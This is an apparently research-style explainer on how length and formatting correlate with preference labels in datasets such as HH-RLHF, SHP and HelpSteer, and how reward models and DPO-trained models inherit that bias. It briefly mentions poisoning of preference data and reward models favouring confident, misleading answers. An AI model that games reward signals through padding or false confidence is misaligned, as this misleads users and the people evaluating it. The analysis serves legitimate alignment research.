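# Length and style in human preference labels, and in the reward models trained on them

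## Preference labels and how their link to length and style is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, where higher means better. Developers of chat assistants use these models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model scores the assistant's responses and training shifts the assistant towards responses that score well. Assistants tend to write longer answers after this training, and researchers have found that many reward models score responses higher for length, lists and other features of style. Finding out whether the people behind the training data wanted this requires looking at preference labels, which record that someone, or some procedure, judged one of two responses to the same prompt to be better.

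In the simplest procedure, a person writes a prompt, language models supply two responses, and a rater reads both and picks one. The pick is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Many datasets are made differently. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three datasets, and only one has labels from human annotators who compared answers. In the second, a rule turns upvotes on Stack Exchange answers into labels. In the third, a language model writes the rejected response under an instruction to be unhelpful, and nobody judges the responses. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) describes another case, UltraFeedback, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scores the responses. A link between length and label therefore means different things in different datasets. An upvote, for example, comes from a person, but possibly one who never read the competing answer.

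### From labels to scores

A dataset of preferences is a list of triples (x, y⁺, y⁻): prompt, chosen response, rejected response. To fit a reward model R to it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)]

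Dividing through by the first exponential gives the shorter form that Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, use:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Only the difference between two scores matters. Adding five points to every response to a prompt changes no probability. Training then looks for the R that makes the recorded labels most likely, which is the same as minimising the average loss over the n pairs:

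Loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(R(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − R(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

This loss does not depend on the rater's reason for choosing a response. Suppose raters choose the longer response in 60% of pairs, and a reward model's only information is which response is longer. The average loss is lowest when the model scores the longer response log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher, which reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.673. The reduction is small, but minimising the loss will produce some such lead unless other features of the text already account for the same choices.

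A label-level correlation is the correlation between a difference in some feature, such as length, and the label. Its size helps indicate where a reward model's bias came from. A model that favors long responses may simply have reproduced its labels if raters chose the longer response much more often than the shorter one. If raters showed little preference for length, the bias more probably arose in training.

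### Four simple measures

The *length gap* is the length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, averaged over pairs:

gap = (1/n) Σ dᵢ, where dᵢ = length(yᵢ⁺) − length(yᵢ⁻)

Researchers measure length in words, characters or tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so length gaps from different papers need converting to the same unit before they can be compared. A 30-word gap is also large for 50-word responses but negligible for 500-word ones. More seriously, a few very long responses can create a gap by themselves.

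*Length-heuristic accuracy*, p, is the share of pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one:

p = (number of pairs with dᵢ > 0) / n

Singhal and colleagues describe p as the accuracy of always predicting that the longer output wins. A value of 50% means no link. Pairs of equal length must be either left out or counted as half a correct prediction each. p ignores the size of the length difference, so one extra word counts as much as three hundred.

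The *correlation 2p − 1* is a rescaling of p, the share of pairs in which the rater chose the longer response. One variable is +1 if the first response is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The other is +1 if the rater chose the first response and −1 if not. When the order of presentation is random, both variables average zero, so their correlation is the average of their product. The product is +1 in a share p of pairs and −1 in the rest, which gives p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) derive the same quantity from Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. When chance agreement is one half, kappa equals (p − 0.5)/0.5 = 2p − 1. The rescaling adds no information, but it can mislead readers who compare papers, because "60% accuracy" and "a correlation of 0.20" are the same finding.

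Some features are either present or absent, a bulleted list for instance. Here the usual figure is the *win rate in discordant pairs*, where a discordant pair is one in which only one response has the feature:

w = a / (a + b)

with a the number of pairs in which only the chosen response has it and b the number in which only the rejected response does. Bharadwaj and colleagues read it off a two-by-two table of chosen against rejected responses. The win rate leaves out how often the feature makes a difference at all. Findeis and colleagues deal with this by multiplying kappa by "relevance", the share of pairs in which their annotator picks one response as showing more of the trait, and they call the product "strength". A win rate of 75% gives a strength of 0.40 if 80% of pairs are relevant and 0.02 if only 4% are. Their trait annotations come from a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash,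 so its errors enter the figure even where people produced the preference labels.

Ten invented pairs, with lengths in words, are enough to make the four measures disagree.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Which response has a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 120 | +300 | chosen only |
| 2 | 180 | 150 | +30 | chosen only |
| 3 | 210 | 170 | +40 | neither |
| 4 | 160 | 130 | +30 | both |
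| 5 | 140 | 160 | −20 | neither |
| 6 | 110 | 140 | −30 | neither |
| 7 | 150 | 160 | −10 | chosen only |
| 8 | 90 | 110 | −20 | neither |
| 9 | 200 | 210 | −10 | rejected only |
| 10 | 130 | 140 | −10 | neither |

Chosen responses average 179 words and rejected ones 149, a length gap of +30 words, or 20%. Yet the longer response is chosen in only four of the ten pairs, so p is 40% and 2p − 1 is −0.20. The whole gap comes from pair 1, because the differences in the other nine cancel exactly. Reporting only the gap would therefore suggest that these raters favoured long answers, the opposite of what p suggests. Pairs 1, 2, 7 and 9 are discordant for lists, and the response with the list is chosen in three of them, a win rate of 75% that rests on only four pairs.

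### The point-biserial correlation

When one variable is continuous and the other takes two values, the ordinary correlation coefficient goes by the name of point-biserial correlation. Bharadwaj and colleagues compute it between the difference in a feature, first response minus second, and the label:

r = [(M₁ − M₀) / s] × √(q₁q₀)

M₁ is the mean difference where the rater chose the first response, M₀ the mean where the rater chose the second, q₁ and q₀ the shares of the two groups, and s the standard deviation of all the differences. If presentation order is random and each response comes first in half the pairs, this simplifies to

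r = μ / √(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the length gap and σ now stands for the standard deviation of chosen-minus-rejected differences. In the invented example μ is 30 words and σ about 93, so r is +0.31, while 2p − 1 for the same pairs was −0.20. Both are correlations between length and label. One uses the number of words and the other only the sign, and a single outlier is enough to set them against each other.

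For a feature that is either present or absent, the win rate w converts directly to a correlation, r = √q × (2w − 1), where q is the share of discordant pairs. The list in the example has q = 0.4 and w = 0.75, so r = 0.32. If only 4% of pairs were discordant, the same win rate would give r = 0.10. A low r may therefore mean that few pairs differ in the feature or that raters are indifferent to it. This r also cannot be compared directly with a correlation with reward scores, because labels take only two values while scores are continuous.

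### Why a visible gap can leave p near 50%

If the differences in length follow a roughly normal distribution, the share of them above zero depends only on the ratio of their mean to their standard deviation:

p = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Take chosen responses that average 220 words, rejected ones that average 200, and a standard deviation of the difference of 200 words. A bar chart would show a gap of 10%. The ratio, however, is 0.1, and p is 54%. For small ratios p is about 50% plus 40 percentage points times μ/σ.

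| μ/σ | p | 2p − 1 | Point-biserial r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.0% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 54.0% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 69.1% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 84.1% | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Some published data fall at the very top of this table. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports, for pairs that it treats as human preferences, an average of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, with a mean difference of 2.87 words. If we assume, for illustration, that the standard deviation of the difference is 500 characters, p is 51.3%. The paper concludes that length alone cannot effectively separate chosen from rejected responses.

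Real differences in length usually have longer tails than the normal curve, so the formula gives a rough idea of magnitudes but doesn't replace counting. It is still useful as a check. Under a normal distribution, a positive gap always goes with a p above 50%, so when a dataset breaks that rule, as the ten pairs do, a few extreme responses are the likely cause.

### Holding other features fixed

Lists tend to make responses longer, so a figure for lists and a figure for length partly count the same choices twice. Bharadwaj and colleagues consider simple correlation insufficient for this reason and turn to rewritten responses that differ mainly in one feature. For labels that already exist, the available remedy is a logistic regression on several differences at once:

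P(first response chosen) = σ(α + β₁ × difference in length + β₂ × difference in lists + …)

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a weighted sum of a few features in place of the neural network and an added term, α, that accounts for any tendency to pick the first response. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the log-odds of a response being chosen per unit of extra length, among pairs that are alike in the other features. If β₁ is 0.2 per hundred words, an extra hundred words would raise a response's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55%.

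*Skewed Score* (2025) sets out a version in which each grader has a separate length coefficient, and tests for a length effect by comparing the model with and without that term. Its worked case uses simulated choices by automated graders, but the same equation serves for people. Since few readers think in log-odds, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) converts the coefficient of a feature back into a win rate. It fits

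Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βD + γx)

with y = 1 if the first response is the preferred one, D = 1 if the feature's value is positive and 0 if it is negative, and x as the control for length. It then reports the average change in predicted win probability when D goes from 0 to 1 and x stays as it was.

A regression coefficient adjusts only for the features the analyst measured, and when two features nearly always occur together, the regression can hardly separate their contributions. A single coefficient for the whole dataset also averages over differences between prompts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) regressed people's ratings on several response features and found that the weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. In the same study, model and position effects alone explained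 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding seven text features raised this to 22.6%.

Zhang and colleagues instead estimate how many bits of information about the label a given family of models can extract from the length difference. A label that is equally likely to go either way holds one bit. If raters prefer the longer response with probability p, a predictor that uses only which response is longer recovers 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 0.03 bits at p = 60%. Their threshold for treating a feature as informative, 0.01 bits, corresponds to a p of about 56%. The method can pick up patterns that a straight-line coefficient misses, such as raters liking moderately longer answers but disliking very long ones. However, the number of bits has no sign, so finding out which way the raters leaned requires a further look at the data.

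### Length and quality

Longer responses may also be better, so a correlation between length and labels, however it is measured, does not by itself show a preference for length. In *JudgmentBench*, for example, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write work products for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set through the prompt, and practising attorneys compared the results in pairs. The output prompted for higher quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The attorneys chose the higher-quality output in 66.9% of pairs, so length-heuristic accuracy is also about 67%. The labels alone don't show whether the attorneys were responding to quality or length.

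The team then brought back 12 of the attorneys for 300 judgments on pairs they had already seen. The excellent output stayed as it was. The model wrote the weaker one afresh, aiming to exceed the excellent output by as many words as the old version had fallen short of it. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the reversal flipped the contribution of length, L, and left everything else, Q, untouched, then

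before = 0.5 + Q + L and after = 0.5 + Q − L

which yields 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. About two thirds of the original advantage over chance would then go with length, although the intervals are wide (5.7 to 20.5 points for L, 0.7 to 13.2 for Q). Yang and colleagues do not call L a bias. Longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, they note, and the rewriting may have altered quality as well as length.

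The team also sorted the original comparisons into four groups by how much the two outputs differed in length. The win rate of the better and longer output was 64.0%, 67.1%, 70.7% and 65.7%, with no clear rise from the smallest differences to the largest. These attorneys may have responded to which document was longer but hardly at all to how much longer it was. If so, p describes their choices better than any measure that counts words.

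## HH-RLHF and SHP: crowdworkers' choices and Reddit votes

Most preference labels are collected under less controlled conditions than those in *JudgmentBench*, where researchers had attorneys compare complete documents. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, paid workers read two responses from a language model and picked one. In SHP (Stanford Human Preferences), the labels come from Reddit users' votes on one another's comments. Longer responses win more often than shorter ones in SHP and in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and the link is stronger in SHP.

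### How crowdworkers produced HH-RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how workers from the online marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork held open-ended conversations with language models, nearly all of them with 52 billion parameters. At each model turn, the worker saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

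For the helpfulness data, workers asked the model for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful answers ("red-teaming") and picked the more harmful response. Training a harmless assistant on the red-teaming data requires reversing its labels, so that the less harmful response is marked as preferred.

Anthropic gave little guidance on what "helpful" meant and did not select workers by the quality of their labels. Workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 pairs. Early in the project, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data, so a few raters' habits may have a large effect on the labels. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response, and Anthropic left out every comparison with the weakest rating. Including these near-ties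 would probably have weakened any link between length and label.

Anthropic told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. A rater who doesn't check facts has more reason to go by what is visible, such as length or an authoritative tone.

The dataset also mixes responses from different stages of the project. The core 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons used a single model. For another 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons, an early reward model first selected among candidate responses, usually 16 of them. If that reward model favored longer responses, both responses in a comparison had been selected partly for length before any worker saw them. A final 22,000 helpfulness comparisons used models that had already gone through reinforcement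 learning. Helpfulness therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the total, so averages over all of HH-RLHF mostly reflect that task.

### How Reddit votes became SHP

SHP contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic-specific forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. According to Stanford's page for the dataset, both comments in a pair directly answer the same post, which asks a question or gives an instruction. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. The comment with the higher score becomes the chosen response, provided it was not posted before the other.

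This condition exists because an early comment has more time to collect votes, so a high score may show only that many people saw it. If a later comment overtakes an earlier one, visibility is a less likely explanation. The page's list of selection criteria states the rule backwards, and Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with SHP's creators, repeat the reversed wording. The page's introduction states the rule correctly, and the data confirm it. One field records how many seconds after the other comment the preferred one was posted, and its value is never negative. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a comparison of training data from people and from models, also states the rule correctly.

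The posting-time rule could create a link between length and preference in SHP. Long comments take more time to write, so they may appear later, and the rule keeps only the pairs in which the later comment won. If the longer comment were the later one in 60% of pairs and voters ignored length, the longer comment would be the chosen one in 60% of the pairs kept. It is unclear how large this effect is in practice, since comments on a popular post arrive over hours and writing a few more paragraphs takes minutes. SHP includes the timestamps needed to check.

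SHP labels also reflect human judgment less reliably than HH-RLHF labels in other ways. Voters did not have to read both comments, and many probably read only one. Scores are public, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so the votes are not independent. Voters may also reward jokes and informality, which have little to do with the helpfulness the label is supposed to reflect. SHP includes up to 50 comments from a post, which allows as many as 1,225 pairs, and a single popular comment can appear in many of them.

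### The length gap in HH-RLHF

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports the lengths, in tokens, of chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF and in Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of short summaries of Reddit posts. The TL;DR labels come from human evaluators, not Reddit votes.

| Measure | HH-RLHF | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, chosen | 79.6 | 37.9 |
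| Mean, rejected | 75.7 | 35.2 |
| Median, chosen | 57.0 | 36.0 |
| Median, rejected | 51.0 | 34.0 |
| Standard deviation, chosen | 74.0 | 13.9 |
| Standard deviation, rejected | 73.3 | 13.4 |

The length gap is 3.9 tokens in HH-RLHF, or 5%, and 2.7 tokens in TL;DR, or 8%. Park and colleagues call both biases small.

These statistics treat chosen and rejected responses as two separate groups. Length-heuristic accuracy, p, depends on differences within pairs, so estimating it from the table takes an assumption about how the two lengths in a pair relate. The simplest is that they are independent. The standard deviation of the difference is then

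σ = √(s₊² + s₋²)

where s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations for chosen and rejected responses. This gives 104.2 tokens for HH-RLHF and 19.3 for TL;DR. Dividing the length gaps by these figures yields ratios of 0.037 and 0.140, and if differences follow a normal distribution, p is 51.5% for HH-RLHF and 55.6% for TL;DR.

Independence is unlikely to hold. A request for a travel plan tends to draw two long responses and a greeting two short ones, and the same model often wrote both. If the lengths in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

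σ = √(s₊² + s₋² − 2ρs₊s₋)

so a positive ρ makes σ smaller and moves p further from 50%. With ρ at 0.5, p would be 52.1% for HH-RLHF and 57.8% for TL;DR. Assuming independence therefore understates the link, as long as the normal curve is a fair description.

For HH-RLHF it is a poor one. The standard deviations are almost as large as the means, and since no response has a negative length, the distribution must have a long tail of very long responses. The medians differ by 6 tokens, more than the means do. One alternative is to assume that the logarithms of the lengths are normally distributed, which changes nothing about which response is longer. The calculation then uses the ratio of the medians, m₊/m₋:

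p = Φ( ln(m₊/m₋) / √(τ₊² + τ₋²) ), where τ² = ln(1 + (standard deviation/mean)²)

If the lengths are independent, this gives about 54% for both datasets, so the apparent contrast between HH-RLHF and TL;DR depends largely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

*Preference learning in shades of gray*, from April 2026, reports averages of 956 and 940 characters, a much smaller relative gap of 1.7%, but it probably counts the entire conversation, including the turns that both responses share. Its sample entries for "chosen" and "rejected" are whole dialogues, and the maximum length is 10,991 characters for both. The average of 956 characters is also roughly 200 tokens, well over twice the mean that Park and colleagues report.

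Shared text adds the same amount to both sides, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The gap of 16 characters is about four tokens, close to the 3.9 tokens in the earlier count. Only the percentage is misleading, because its denominator includes the shared text. The same problem may affect the paper's results on style, which show almost no correlation between the label and sentiment (0.017) or politeness markers (−0.007). If these measures also cover whole dialogues, the shared turns would make any difference between the final responses harder to detect.

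### Picking the longer response

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined how an attacker could manipulate a language model by adding a few pairs to its preference data. To find out whether length could explain their results, they also counted how often the longer response was the chosen one in the original data. It was chosen in 58.9% of pairs in the core helpfulness data of HH-RLHF and 62.3% in SHP. As correlations (2p − 1), these are 0.18 and 0.25.

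If Baumgärtner and colleagues used the same held-out data as for their reward models, the figures come from 2,354 HH-RLHF pairs and 18,409 SHP pairs, with standard errors of about 1 and 0.4 percentage points. The SHP figure is less certain than its standard error suggests, because the pairs come from only 2,123 posts and many share a comment. Even so, the 3.4-point difference between the datasets is probably not due to chance.

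The figure of 58.9% is also well above the 52% to 54% that the average lengths in HH-RLHF imply. Lengths within a pair may be strongly correlated, or the link may be weaker in responses from later stages of the project. The harmlessness data may also pull the average down. When a red-teamer picks a detailed harmful answer over a brief refusal, reversing the labels makes the refusal the chosen response. If this happens often, shorter responses would win in the harmlessness data, and pooling it with the helpfulness data would hide their opposite length preferences. This is a conjecture, because Baumgärtner and colleagues used only the helpfulness data, and Zhang and colleagues tested the harmlessness data for profanity but not for length.

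In SHP, picking the longer comment predicts 62.3% of the labels. According to Stanford's page, a language model with 3 billion parameters trained on all the training pairs should predict 72% to 73% of the held-out labels. Picking the longer comment therefore achieves more than half of that model's improvement over the 50% expected by chance.

### How much of the label length can predict

The accuracy of the longer-response rule leaves open whether length adds anything to the rest of the text, or the text anything to length. Zhang and colleagues address both questions with their count of the bits that a model can extract, which they call usable information. They train a small language model, T5-base, to predict the label from some input, and train it again with no input at all. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty:

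I(X→Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model given no input assigns to the correct label. H(Y|X) is the same average for the model given the input X.

The team then tested length alone by supplying only the difference in word count. To remove the difference in length, they repeated the shorter response until it was as long as the other. They also measured how much the full text adds for a model that already has one of these inputs. The results, in bits, were as follows.

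| Test | What the model learns from | SHP | HH-RLHF, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | the full text of both responses | 0.117 | not reported |
| Applicability | the difference in length only | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Sufficiency | what the full text adds to the length difference | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Exclusivity | the responses after equalising their length | 0.031 | not reported |
| Necessity | what the full text adds to the equalised responses | 0.073 | not reported |

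Length is "applicable" in both datasets by the team's threshold of 0.01 bits, because a model can learn something about the label from length alone. It is not "sufficient" in either, because the text still adds information once the model has the length difference. In SHP, equalising the lengths leaves only 0.031 bits, about a quarter of what the full text provides. Some of this loss may come from the method itself, which can repeat a comment several times to equalise lengths, producing strange text for a language model to judge.

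Text and length together provide 0.135 bits of information in SHP and 0.116 in HH-RLHF, calculated by adding the applicability and sufficiency figures. Length alone supplies about half of the total in SHP and about a third in HH-RLHF. The SHP total is higher than the 0.117 bits from the text alone, even though the text already contains its own length. This may be noise, or T5-base may be bad at counting words and benefit from being given the length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found a similar benefit on HH-RLHF, where supplying length as a separate input raised the accuracy of its best reward model from 72% to 75%.

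The size of the length difference probably helps to predict the label, in addition to which response is longer. With the accuracies from *Best-of-Venom*, a rule that uses only which response is longer would extract 0.044 bits from SHP and 0.023 bits from the helpfulness data. Zhang and colleagues obtained about one and a half times as much in each case, though the samples and methods differ. In SHP, predictions from length were also right more often when the difference was large. The attorneys' choices in *JudgmentBench* showed no such pattern.

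Zhang and colleagues conclude from the stronger result for SHP that the length artifact is more prevalent in web data than in crowdsourced data. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of voting, because the two datasets differ in many other ways. People wrote the SHP comments, while models wrote the HH-RLHF responses, and the posting-time rule applies only to SHP. SHP pairs also often differ greatly in length, with one comment at least roughly twice as long as the other in about 45% of the pairs the team used for training.

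A link between length and preference may also reflect real differences in quality. *WorldPM* (2025), which trains preference models on forum data, also finds that longer replies tend to get more upvotes. It considers this natural, because longer replies usually take more effort to write and may be better as a result. The same explanation could apply to Singhal and colleagues' Stack Exchange labels, which also come from upvotes. It is less convincing for HH-RLHF, because language models wrote the replies and a model's longer reply doesn't reflect more effort.

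Zhang and colleagues removed every SHP pair in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, which reduced the training data from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on each version. With the filtered data, the model's average response fell from 108.8 words to 56.6, while its accuracy in predicting held-out preferences fell by only 0.11%. The removed pairs were therefore responsible for much of the length of the model's responses but contributed little to its accuracy. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, although removing almost half the pairs may also have changed the mix of topics and writing styles.

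SHP may have problems besides length. In *Human or Synthetic?*, models trained on SHP did worse than those trained on any other human source. They fell below the untrained baseline in every model family, and their output lengths varied more than those of any other configuration. Restricting the data by subject and filtering it by score did not close the gap, so *Human or Synthetic?* suggests that the problem is in the preference signal.

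### From a small gap to responses twice as long

Park and colleagues compared the lengths in HH-RLHF and TL;DR with what a model writes after learning from them. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the labels without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, as measured against the model's starting point. The method still implies a reward for every response:

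r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the trained model gives to response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly training discourages departures from it.

The team trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on each dataset and sampled 256 answers for each of three values of β. The sampled answers were, on average, about twice as long as those in the data, where chosen and rejected responses differ in length by only 5% to 8%. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

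It would be tempting to infer that the implied reward had a far stronger length bias than the labels. But output length also depends on how far training lets the model move towards whatever scores well. In theory the best policy for a given reward is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β )

Suppose the reward rises by 0.0015 points per token and depends on length in no other way. This bias is weak, since a response 100 tokens longer would win only 53.7% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose also that the starting model's lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 74 tokens, as in HH-RLHF. The formula then adds 74² × 0.0015/β tokens to the average response, or 16 tokens at β = 0.5, 82 at β = 0.1 and 164 at β = 0.05. If the average starts at about 80 tokens, β = 0.1 is enough to double it. The reward is the same for all three values of β, and labels that followed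 it would favour the longer response in about 53% of pairs, close to what the average lengths in HH-RLHF imply.

This calculation shows that a doubling can occur even if the reward is no more biased than the labels. Park and colleagues instead conclude that the bias emerges when the reward is applied to text unlike anything in the training data. They found that the implied reward had little or no correlation with length on the chosen and rejected responses in the data, but that length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the trained model's own answers.

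Part of that contrast may follow from the definition of the implied reward. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the reward is too. When the trained model writes the text, it tends to pick tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the starting model does, and each token's expected contribution to the reward is never negative. Longer answers contain more tokens, so some correlation between reward and length would appear even if the model had learned nothing about length from the labels. A regression of reward on length does not separate this effect from what the model learned about length.

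Separate reward models can also go wrong on unfamiliar text. Bai and colleagues tested the ones trained on HH-RLHF and found three confident mistakes. In each, the model preferred a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading response to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it preferred several paragraphs on American presidential elections that contained errors to a two-sentence apology. Anthropic's researchers had written both responses, whereas the training data contained only text from models. Because the responses differ in length, confidence and accuracy, it is unclear from this example which feature misled the reward model.

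Park and colleagues' remedy shows more clearly that output length alone can't reveal whether a model's reward still correlates with length. They added a penalty for each token to the training objective, which brought answer lengths much closer to the starting model's. With GPT-4 as the judge, penalised models trained at low β won almost 20% more often on HH-RLHF than ordinary models whose answers were equally long. Yet the implied reward of the penalised models still correlated strongly with length on their own answers.

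## HelpSteer: ratings of verbosity and helpfulness

Paid annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets score every response separately for helpfulness and verbosity. Researchers can therefore check how strongly the two ratings correlate, whereas a choice between two responses doesn't reveal whether length influenced it. The correlation was 0.26 in the first dataset (2023) and 0.06 in the second (2024). This drop doesn't necessarily mean that annotators stopped rewarding long answers, because the correlations mix responses to different prompts, and chosen responses are still longer than rejected ones in the third dataset (2025).

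### Five ratings for each response

For the first dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had a language model with 43 billion parameters write four responses to each of 10,459 prompts. About 200 annotators in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, rated the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- helpfulness, the overall usefulness of the response
- correctness, which covers factual accuracy and whether anything the prompt asked for is missing
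- coherence, meaning clarity and consistency without repetition
- complexity, or how much education the language demands
- verbosity, or how long and detailed the response is for what the prompt requires

Annotators rated each response independently of the others. This takes less work than comparing every pair, because four responses need four ratings but six comparisons. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

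*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five scales but collected only two responses per prompt, for 10,681 prompts. At least three annotators rated each response, compared with one in HelpSteer, and they rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other.

Neither set of ratings contains preference labels. To create them, the HelpSteer2 team marked the response with the higher helpfulness score as chosen and discarded ties. This removed nearly three in ten prompts and left 7,221 training pairs.

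The same annotators also compared the two responses directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later published these choices. The scale ran from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. The direct preferences correlate strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings, but in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. If length matters mainly in close decisions, labels derived from ratings will understate its influence, because they leave out the pairs with equal ratings.

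### Rated verbosity is not length

Under the guidelines, annotators should rate verbosity relative to what a user would expect from the prompt, so two responses of the same length can get different ratings. In one example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph on a pop song contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness. An eight-word sentence with the same content gets 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness. The average verbosity rating in HelpSteer2 is also 2, although the responses are on average about thirty times as long as that sentence.

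HelpSteer's verbosity scale doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding. A response can get the top rating because it is rich in insight or because it repeats itself. Repetition is supposed to lower the coherence rating, and missing information is supposed to lower the correctness rating. An annotator who follows the guidelines therefore has little reason to reward or penalize verbosity for its own sake.

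Annotators also agreed less on verbosity than on helpfulness. In the final HelpSteer2 data, their agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa) was 0.55 for verbosity and 0.79 for helpfulness.

### Correlations with helpfulness

The table gives the correlation of each feature with rated helpfulness, across all responses in each dataset.

| Feature | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
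| Correctness | 0.8525 | 0.9430 |
| Coherence | 0.6348 | 0.4979 |
| Complexity | 0.2361 | 0.1805 |
| Verbosity | 0.2555 | 0.0600 |
| Response length, characters | 0.1951 | 0.0845 |

Even the higher figure for verbosity doesn't show that annotators rewarded answers for being long. Correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness in HelpSteer (the square of their correlation). Wang and colleagues' regression on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity explained 73.0%, so the other three attributes together added about 0.3 percentage points. Verbosity's contribution was statistically significant, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny effect can be significant. The more verbose responses in HelpSteer probably got higher helpfulness ratings mainly because they were more complete or accurate.

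### Why the correlation fell

Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the HelpSteer2 annotators less than the HelpSteer annotators. They consider this good for training because a reward model can learn that verbose answers are not much more helpful. However, the prompts, the responses and the annotation procedure all changed between the two datasets.

Some of the fall comes from how widely the ratings vary. A correlation r between verbosity and helpfulness corresponds to a slope of

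slope = r × (standard deviation of helpfulness) / (standard deviation of verbosity)

which is the change in helpfulness that goes with one extra point of verbosity. The slope fell from 0.27 to 0.10. Verbosity ratings also varied less in HelpSteer2 (a standard deviation of 0.76, down from 0.93), while helpfulness ratings varied more (1.27, up from 0.98). Had the slope stayed at 0.27, these changes in spread would still have reduced the correlation to 0.16. The rest of the fall needs another explanation.

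New guidelines probably don't explain the difference between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, because the descriptions of the five verbosity levels are almost identical in both. HelpSteer2 adds a few clarifications, such as that a very long list usually counts as verbose even if each item is short.

The annotation procedure changed much more. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, kept the three ratings that agreed most for each response, and excluded about half of all annotations. A generous annotator may give high marks on every scale, which creates a spurious correlation between verbosity and helpfulness, and averaging three people's ratings could weaken it. But a response's length in characters doesn't depend on who rates it, and the correlation between length and helpfulness also fell, from 0.20 to 0.08. Averaging should have raised that correlation by reducing random error in the helpfulness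 ratings, so it can't be the whole explanation. The new annotators may also have cared less about length.

Differences in the responses are a more promising explanation. Their average length tripled from 497 characters in HelpSteer to 1,493 in HelpSteer2. An extra sentence may add something the user needs when a response has only a few sentences, but it is more likely to be unnecessary when the response is three times as long. HelpSteer's responses all came from one model, whereas HelpSteer2's came from several generations of NVIDIA models, one outside model and, for 5.9% of responses, human writers. NVIDIA also produced some responses by asking a model to match randomly chosen attribute values, such as a particular level of verbosity. To the extent that the model complied, this weakened the link between verbosity and quality by design.

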